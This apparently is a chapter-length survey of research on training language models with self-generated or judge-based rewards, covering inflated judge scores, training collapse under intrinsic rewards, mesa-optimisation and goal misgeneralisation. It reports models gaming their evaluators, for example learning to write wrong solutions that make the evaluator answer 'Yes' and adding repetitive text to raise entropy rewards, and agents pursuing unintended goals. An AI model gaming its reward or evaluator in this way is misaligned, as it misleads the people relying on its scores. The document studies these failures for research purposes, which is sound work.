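F ≤ 1 − S

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The 71.9% rate is far above this, so the judge that received only an instruction can't have been working independently. From the excess of 0.649, Zhou calculates that the judge's supposedly independent answer contained at least 1.2 bits of information about the answer it was judging, slightly more than a yes-or-no answer can provide. This calculation assumes that the judge tried to solve each problem and compare the results.

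A judge that can see the other answer might still copy it before committing, so the 1.2% is an experimental result, not a guarantee. Hiding the other answer until the judge has finished rules out copying. On the full test set, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after training, and 97% of correct ones.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. The policy and the judge were the same model, but with reasoning off the policy solved about 21% of the problems, while the judge solved 93% when it worked independently. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that scored answers directly could write at most 256 tokens, and the one that solved the problems first could write up to 2,048. The results don't separate the effect of committing to an answer from that of having more room to work it out.

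When Zhou used the judge's hidden-answer verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat. In effect, the judge writes an answer key, and about 7% of that key is wrong. Training could teach the policy to repeat those mistakes, and the key is still an internal signal if the judge and the policy are the same model.

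The method also fails if the judge can't do the task. When judges committed to their own solution before choosing among 16 programs, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge but grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Essays are also much harder to compare than answers to a maths problem with one correct number, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

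### Adding a few correct answers

Zhou's training runs were short, and accuracy stayed flat. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training collapse in a much longer run. A model wrote solutions to reasoning problems and then, as the evaluator, answered questions about whether they were good. Its accuracy improved considerably at first. Later, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes".

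Stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of problems begins to fall would avoid the collapse, but the evaluator would be just as easy to fool. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 10%, or even 1%, of the prompts prevented the collapse. So few answers may be enough because the same parameters produce every solution. A trick that loses reward on the checked prompts also becomes less likely on the others, as long as the model can't tell which prompts the evaluator has answers for.

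### A calibrated judge

Before training, Agnihotri and Kapoor used correct answers to calibrate the judge's scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The average score then equals the policy's accuracy, so the proxy gap is zero while the calibration holds. But calibration isn't enough to make a useful reward. If a policy is right 72% of the time, a judge that scores every answer 0.72 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy can't learn from it because correct and incorrect answers get the same reward.

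Their judge is a separate model with about 26 billion parameters, and it doesn't change during training. It reads a problem and an answer, and gives a probability p that the answer is correct. It does this twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and averages the results to reduce any bias towards the first option. A formula with two adjustable numbers then corrects the probability:

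reward = 1 / (1 + exp[−a · ln(p / (1 − p)) − b])

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, and obtained a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. With these values, a raw probability of 0.9 becomes a reward of about 0.85, and 0.5 becomes about 0.36.

They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths problems for 100 steps, with reference answers used only for comparison. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems after training with different rewards.

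| Reward | Accuracy | Average reward minus accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated the same way | 75.5% | −0.13 to −0.09 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 76.8% | −0.06 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 76.9% | 0 |

The policy's answers grew from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056. The extra length was probably useful reasoning rather than padding to raise the judge's scores, because training on the correct answers lengthened them almost as much, to 1,049 tokens.

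This is a counterexample to the idea that the scores of any judge without an answer key will diverge from true accuracy. It doesn't show that a model can safely grade itself, because the judge was a separate model about 15 times larger than the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. The scores from the ordinary judge, built on the same base model, also stayed below true accuracy, so their special design can't be the only reason that the reward didn't inflate. The policy started at 72% accuracy, which left less room for a gap than in Zhou's main experiment. Each result comes from a single run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

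The judge did less well on hard problems. A second experiment trained the same policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training, so the gap seems to reflect poor calibration on hard problems rather than the policy learning to fool the judge. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1% on the 500 test problems. Training on the same hard problems with correct answers gave 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

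The calibration also transferred poorly to code. Of the programs to which the judge assigned a raw probability of correctness above 0.9, only 74% were correct. Refitting the formula on 100 labelled programs reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the remaining overconfidence to the judge reading programs without running them, so it can miss unusual cases that a hidden test would catch.

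## Rewarding a model for confidence or agreement with itself

A language model can also train on an intrinsic reward that involves no judging step, such as its confidence in an answer or how often its answers agree with each other. On maths problems, these rewards often raise accuracy at first, sometimes by nearly as much as rewards based on an answer key. If training continues, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

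### Five intrinsic rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position t it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Here, pₜ is this distribution and yₜ is the token the model actually writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards for a response of T tokens.

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
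| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Each distribution is far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) · Σ H(pₜ) | Few tokens are plausible at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) · Σ ln pₜ(yₜ) | The model wrote tokens it considered likely |
| Probability | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … | The model considered the whole response likely |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common of N attempts, otherwise 0 | The attempts agree |

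Here U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and H is entropy. If the vocabulary has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 25%, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 1.39. If the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, self-certainty is 2.08 and entropy is 0.17.

None of these formulas includes the correct answer. By contrast, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's stated confidence against an answer key, so the reward is external feedback.

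### Early successes and the first breakdowns

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses majority votes to train a model on the questions in a test without showing it the answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected results from TTRL and similar methods. TTRL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three maths benchmarks from 35.3% to 65.0%. A model trained from the same starting point with correct answers reached 62.0%, but it trained on other problems, so the comparison favours TTRL.

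Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues published the same year, uses self-certainty as its only reward. Across six models, it achieved 76% to 111% of the improvement that came from training with correct answers. The largest gain was from 4.6% to 62.1%, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Much of this gain probably came from learning to give answers in the expected format, since a model from the same family with twice as many parameters scored 60.9% before any such training. A paper by He and colleagues cites a 2025 study that attributes early gains from intrinsic rewards to this kind of learning.

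Shafayat and colleagues also used majority votes in 2025, with more mixed results. In their least successful setting, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 52% to 71%, while training with correct answers took it to 86.5%. When they trained for longer, according to Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In the extreme case, the model gave the same answer to every problem, which earned the maximum reward because all its attempts agreed.

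### How a vote reinforces itself

He and colleagues explain the effect of majority voting by following a single problem. Suppose that a share p of the model's attempts end in the most common answer. Those attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If each step of training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, the best new policy multiplies the probability of every rewarded attempt by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of the majority answer therefore become

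p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer's share rises from 40% to 64% after one step, 83% after two and 93% after three. If that answer is right, the model's accuracy on the problem rises with it. If it is wrong, a right answer that started with a 35% share falls to about 4% after three steps. He et al. call this sharpening, because it strengthens the model's existing preference whether or not that preference is correct. They extend the argument less formally to the other intrinsic rewards.

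According to their theorem, the majority answer's share approaches 100%, and the gap shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β) per step. In the main text, they assume only that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. Those assumptions don't imply the stated rate, or even that the share approaches 100%. A share that rose from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5% and 48.75%, with each gain half the size of the last, would satisfy both assumptions but never pass 50%.

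The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each real step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best new policy. This is enough to guarantee convergence. If that fraction is always η, the distance from 100% eventually shrinks at each step by a factor of

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

This equals e^(−1/β) only when η is 1, meaning every step is exact. With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 for exact steps but 0.94 if each step goes only a tenth of the way. Even exact steps approach the stated rate only gradually. In the 40% example, the distance first falls from 60% to 36%, a factor of 0.59. The theorem's rate therefore limits how fast sharpening can happen under this model, and real training should be slower. The formula also can't predict how many steps the main experiments would take, because their default settings had no KL penalty and so no value of β.

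The evidence for the direction of the change is stronger. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and was above 98% after 50. Their main experiments used only eight attempts per vote, which makes the majority less stable. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins a vote of eight outright about 17% of the time.

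### What happened in longer runs

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training by majority vote matched or beat training with correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

The researchers tried to prevent this training collapse by changing four settings for each of the five rewards. Drawing more attempts per problem makes a majority vote more reliable, but it made collapse happen sooner. Majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, training still collapsed after around 1,000 steps,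 about four passes through the data.

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this for self-certainty, because training with that reward neither collapsed nor improved much when they varied the number of attempts. But Intuitor, which uses the same reward, has collapsed completely in other researchers' experiments.

The five rewards led to three patterns of failure:

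- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting lost accuracy most slowly.
- **Very short responses.** The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it favours brevity. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
- **Repetition.** Both entropy rewards are averages, so a model can improve them by adding predictable text. If 10 tokens have an entropy of 1 each, adding 90 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average from 1 to 0.11.

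He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. In two others it corrected a wrong answer, and in the last it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Sharpening the model's answers to individual problems explains why accuracy can rise at first. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems, but the model gives that answer only 40% of the time. If it always gave its most common answer, its accuracy would rise to 60%. A later fall almost to zero is harder to explain, because the model should still get those 60% of problems right.

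### Why small datasets were safer

Whether training collapses seems to depend on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the runs with 32 never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

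Training on 40 problems from a maths competition was also stable, and it improved scores on that competition and another. This may be why test-time methods such as TTRL often work well.

A training run can be stable even when the model learns wrong answers to its training problems. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, but accuracy on other competition problems had improved. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches the rest. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 with 32 training problems and about twice that with 512.

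### Which warning signs need an answer key

He and colleagues propose using collapse as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key.

Reward accuracy can be high even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose three of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The vote makes four errors by rewarding the three matching attempts and not the correct one. It correctly gives the other four no reward, so reward accuracy is 50%. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, reward accuracy is zero.

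Across seven models from three families, the models that collapsed later also improved more when the researchers trained them with correct answers. Measuring how long a model takes to collapse could therefore help a developer choose which model to train. With settings that sped up collapse, the seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Training them all with correct answers used 5.6 times as many tokens as this test.

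Measuring the Model Collapse Step requires correct answers, because it uses reward accuracy, which compares each reward with an answer key. He et al. say that the step requires no correct answers, but this is true only of the training.

| Signal | Needs an answer key? | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on separate problems | Yes | Falls during collapse |
| Share of majority answers that are right | Yes | Falls as votes get worse |
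| Reward accuracy | Yes | Approaches zero when attempts agree on wrong answers |
| Majority-vote reward | No | Rises in both good and bad runs |
| Entropy | No | Falls in both good and bad runs |
| Response length | No | Reveals very short or repetitive responses |
| Number of different answers in a batch | No | Falls when the model gives many problems the same answer |

The last signal is a fall in the number of different final answers in each batch. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models by majority vote and found that this number fell at the same time as accuracy. Unrelated maths problems should have many different answers, so a sharp fall is suspicious even if nobody knows which answers are right. However, this signal would miss a model that gives each problem its own wrong answer. It may also appear too late to give early warning, since accuracy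 fell at the same time.

Ye and colleagues think collapse occurs because training can make common answers more likely without improving the reasoning before them. Their method still rewards an attempt according to how many others reach the same answer, but it trains the model only on the reasoning and formatting, not the answer itself. Their runs remained stable, and on Qwen2.5-7B the average score over nine benchmarks was 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for majority voting and 43.9% for training with correct answers. For baselines that collapsed, the researchers used the checkpoint with the best validation score, which they needed an answer key to identify.

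### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues object that studying one problem at a time gives a misleading picture of training, because a model normally learns from a batch of problems at once and every problem affects the same parameters. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on its own problem. The overall effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the parameters in the same direction.

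They compare the update that a batch produces under majority voting with the one it would produce under an answer key:

vote update = (1 − s) · key update + misdirection

Here s is the shrinkage, the part of the correct update that voting fails to deliver. It makes the step smaller but doesn't change its direction. The misdirection is at right angles to the correct update and does change the direction. If m is its length relative to the correct update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

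(1 − s) / √[(1 − s)² + m²]

A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote, s was 0.02 and m was 0.24. This gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of about 14 degrees.

The misdirection stays small because unrelated errors tend to cancel. If B gradients each have a length of 1 and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, the length of their sum is

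√[B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ)]

The sum of 256 gradients of equal length is about 16 times as long as one gradient if they are unrelated, and about 41 times as long if the average cosine between them (ρ) is 0.022. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between the correct gradients for problems where the majority answer was right. For the errors that voting introduced, the average was 0.0004 or less before training, about the same as for a randomly chosen reward. The correct signal therefore grows faster than the errors as batches get larger.

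To test this on five models, the researchers split the problems in half and compared the voting update from one half with the answer-key update from the other. Two answer-key updates from different halves had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its problem. After correcting for this noise, the estimated cosine between the voting and answer-key updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model. Estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error. The least certain estimate, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, is compatible with a true cosine as low as 0.92.

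A further experiment separated the effect of the number of reward errors from the effect of their pattern. The researchers started with correct rewards and reversed some of them, either at random or by applying the same rule to every problem. The rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the answer key | Corrected cosine |
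|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reversals by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reversals by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Intuitor's self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

Random reversals left the update's direction unchanged, but the same number of errors in a shared direction ruined it. With more of these errors, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Self-certainty also did worse than majority voting, because it favours confident responses on every problem. Response length explains part of the gap, and correcting for it raised self-certainty's cosine to 0.969.

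The comparison leaves out problems on which the attempts were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives every attempt the same reward and so produces no update. Voting can still reinforce a wrong answer when the attempts are all wrong but disagree. When Wilson and colleagues included the omitted problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the correct update. The corrected cosine was still 0.985, which suggests that these extra errors also mostly cancel in large batches.

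Similar updates don't guarantee similar results at the end of training. On 500 maths problems, the model's majority answer was 74.7% accurate before training. After 20 steps, it was 77.2% accurate with voting and 84.5% accurate with the answer key. Wilson and colleagues call their result local, meaning it compares updates at particular points in training and does not show that two whole runs will match. Their runs also lasted only 26 steps, and they did not analyse a sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15 of the voting run.

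### How far both accounts can hold

The two accounts disagree about what happens to an individual wrong answer in ordinary training. He and colleagues ran 25 experiments that each trained on a single problem, so other problems could not correct its errors as they can in a batch. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard problems outside the training set for which the model's majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 steps of training by majority vote, the majority answer was right for 13 of them. Of 68 problems it had initially got right, only three became wrong.

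He and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model on each of six problems separately. Training mostly reinforced the model's wrong answers to those problems, but the model learned to answer two others correctly. They had chosen these two from problems that the model could also learn to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so they may not be typical.

Both accounts are compatible with a model that improves early and collapses later, because errors might cancel at first and then begin to share a direction. Wilson and colleagues found a slight sign of this between steps 3 and 11, when the average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. The errors added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would, but far more slowly than the correct signal. A more direct test would be to measure whether errors become more aligned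 as a run collapses, which neither team did.

Ding proposes a mechanism that could connect the accounts. In Ding's mathematical model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the model's preference on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The number uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all of them. For example, v could represent a general preference for a certain number, with λ as the strength of its effect. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, so the model takes longer to become confident about each problem as N grows. But v receives signal from every problem, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. A larger dataset therefore gives v more time to grow before the individual answers become fixed.

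With three attempts per vote, a small shared preference grows only while the model gives its favourite answers less than about 79% of the time. Collapse requires roughly this many problems:

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(p)])

Here δ is the initial size of the shared preference, p is the initial share of each favourite answer, F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) measures how quickly a vote reinforces that answer, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. If δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.2, the threshold is about 170 problems when p is 60% and about 850 when p is 70%. When p is above 79%, a small shared preference fades however many problems there are.

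This would explain why the runs with few problems were stable and the larger ones drifted towards a single answer. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that shared errors are the dangerous ones. But Wilson's group also predicts that errors will accumulate when a model revisits the same problems, and He and colleagues' 32-problem runs revisited each problem hundreds of times without a general collapse. Ding's model resolves much of this conflict, because the answers to a few problems become fixed, right or wrong, before the shared preference can spread.

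Ding's evidence comes from simulations and a small Transformer, not a large language model. Removing the shared direction from the Transformer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Rewarding the network for using a variety of answers stopped it from favouring one answer everywhere, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered. Ding's predictions from the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse.

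### Selective internal feedback

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, tried to make self-certainty a more durable reward. They first reproduced the failure by training Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

They suspected that averaging was part of the problem, because a response can have a high average if the model is extremely confident about some tokens but unsure about others. In one example, a model trained with Intuitor repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. Its average self-certainty was higher than it had been at the best point in training.

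Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), compares responses to the same problem at several levels of confidence:

1. It sorts the tokens in each response from the most to the least certain, and averages their self-certainty in ten windows spread across this ranking.
2. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

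With eight responses, a winner must therefore beat at least six of the other seven. A very high score in one or two windows isn't enough. The method excludes responses that are too short to compare and skips any problem on which all the remaining responses get the same reward.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 maths and science benchmarks. The SIF figures come from the end of training, while the Intuitor figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

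| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat training with correct answers on two of the three models. But the comparison used one method of training with correct answers, and different settings might have improved it, so the result is not enough to show that confidence is a better training signal than correct answers.

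The details of SIF seem to matter. Giving a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty led to validation accuracy that peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. Keeping Intuitor's reward and discarding 40% of responses at random left accuracy at 15.1%. The responses that SIF's filter kept were also 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full batch, even though the filter didn't use correct answers to choose them.

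SIF slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Between the middle and the end of training, accuracy on the training batches fell from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF, and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. Lu and colleagues tested models with at most 3 billion parameters and a relatively small training set, so SIF might only postpone collapse in longer runs. Because its reward is entirely internal, a developer would still need an outside check to know when to stop training.

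## Goals and models of the test that form inside a network

In the cases so far, researchers chose the score that training increased, even when the model computed it from its own text. Training can also give a network a goal that nobody specified. If that goal matches the reward in every training situation, the training score does not reveal it, and the network may keep pursuing the goal in new situations where doing so earns no reward. A network can also learn how its evaluator works before it starts to exploit the evaluator. Researchers have begun to look for both unspecified goals and knowledge of the evaluator in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input.

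### Optimisers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for better parameters. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because, although a designer searched for a shape that keeps water in the bottle, the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

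If gradient descent produces a network that carries out a search of its own, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". It also introduces these terms:

- The base objective is what training uses to choose between networks, such as total reward.
- The mesa-objective is what the network's own search uses to choose between actions.
- The behavioural objective is what a system seems to pursue, judging only from its behaviour.
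- A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

An observer can always define a reward that a system's behaviour maximises, so even a brick has a behavioural objective. Behaviour that looks purposeful is therefore weak evidence of a mesa-objective.

In one of the paper's examples, training rewards a robot for cleaning, but the robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Training might favour a proxy like this because it saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would need to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe with much less thought.

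### Why training can't separate two goals

Gradient descent searches for the parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores highest on the base objective. A mesa-optimiser with those parameters selects π_θ to score highest on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects training only through the policy, so two networks that behave identically during training get identical scores, even if their mesa-objectives differ.

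Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a reward for reaching doors that are always red, much like the red goal in Turner's mazes.

The updates are identical too. A basic policy-gradient method changes the parameters in the direction

average of R(τ) · ∇ ln π(τ)

where τ is one complete attempt at the task, R(τ) is its reward, and ∇ ln π(τ) is the direction that makes that attempt more likely. If a second reward function gives every training attempt the same reward as the first, both lead to exactly the same training run. The goal that results must then depend on something else, such as which features the network learns most easily.

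The number of possible goals grows quickly with the number of features that identify the target. Suppose that the target in every training level is yellow, round, on the far right and beside a wall, and that no other object has any of these features. A goal could refer to one or more of the four features, and all 15 combinations pick out the target. Maier and colleagues note more generally that far more predictors fit a finite dataset than are correct.

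Even data that could separate two goals may fail to do so. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favour either goal.

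A more competent agent may still have learned the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that an agent which performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. The proof takes the agent's goal as given. The paper adds a lemma that if the training environment fits two substantially different goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one in other environments.

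### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. They trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

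The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

The agent still collected some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training for *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.5%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

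Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. An agent that ignored the coin and missed it in about 41% of such levels, as Armstrong's agent did, would lose less than 1% of the available reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

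Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to choose between two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. Their method, a proprietary product of the company Aligned AI, produced the two functions by comparing the training data with unlabelled images from 50 new levels. Because the method had narrowed the possibilities to two, the person needed to give only one bit of external feedback. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that maximised the average of the two functions without the person's answer.

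In CoinRun, the network's critic, which estimates future reward, also gave estimates that were detached from actual reward. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The estimates stayed high in places where the agent would earn nothing.

### A goal or a habit

Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. In one of their tests, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right, beyond the point that its critic rated highest. An agent searching for highly rated positions would have stopped or turned back. The result fits a simple habit of moving right at least as well as it fits a goal.

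The researchers also proposed a formal test of whether a path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or following a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. For paths that led to a goal's old position after the goal had moved, the first explanation was about 8 million times more probable. But the researchers generated those paths with simple rules in a small grid, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The test also uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether the agent carries out a search.

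Later experiments showed that learned preferences can be quite orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering every pair from a set of 24. They scored each object using the formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices between answers.

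No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although training had never included a choice between two rewarded objects. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after a second stage that didn't reward them.

It is harder to predict which preferences an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

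Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so evidence that these agents have mesa-objectives has to come from inside the network. Orderly preferences don't settle the question, because a network that simply moves towards whatever most resembles its training target would also have orderly preferences. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that failing agents kept enough skill to score well on a proxy goal, but this evidence has the same limitation.

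### Plans inside networks

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban without a built-in world model or planning algorithm (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a concept from the network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off.

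These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers.

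| Edited plan | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where it pushes a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a search. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the agent replaces a blocked route with a better one. The paper also doesn't identify a separate objective that the network uses to score plans. The plans were aimed at solving the puzzle, which is what the reward was meant to encourage, so the Sokoban agent seems to search without having a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent did misgeneralise, but it showed no clear sign of search.

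In language models, the evidence so far concerns much shorter plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Predicting the word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which doesn't need to plan.

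Researchers asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter model usually did so, and had internal features that represented "accountant" before it wrote the article. Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely. When smaller models failed to write the right article, making the features five times stronger often corrected it.

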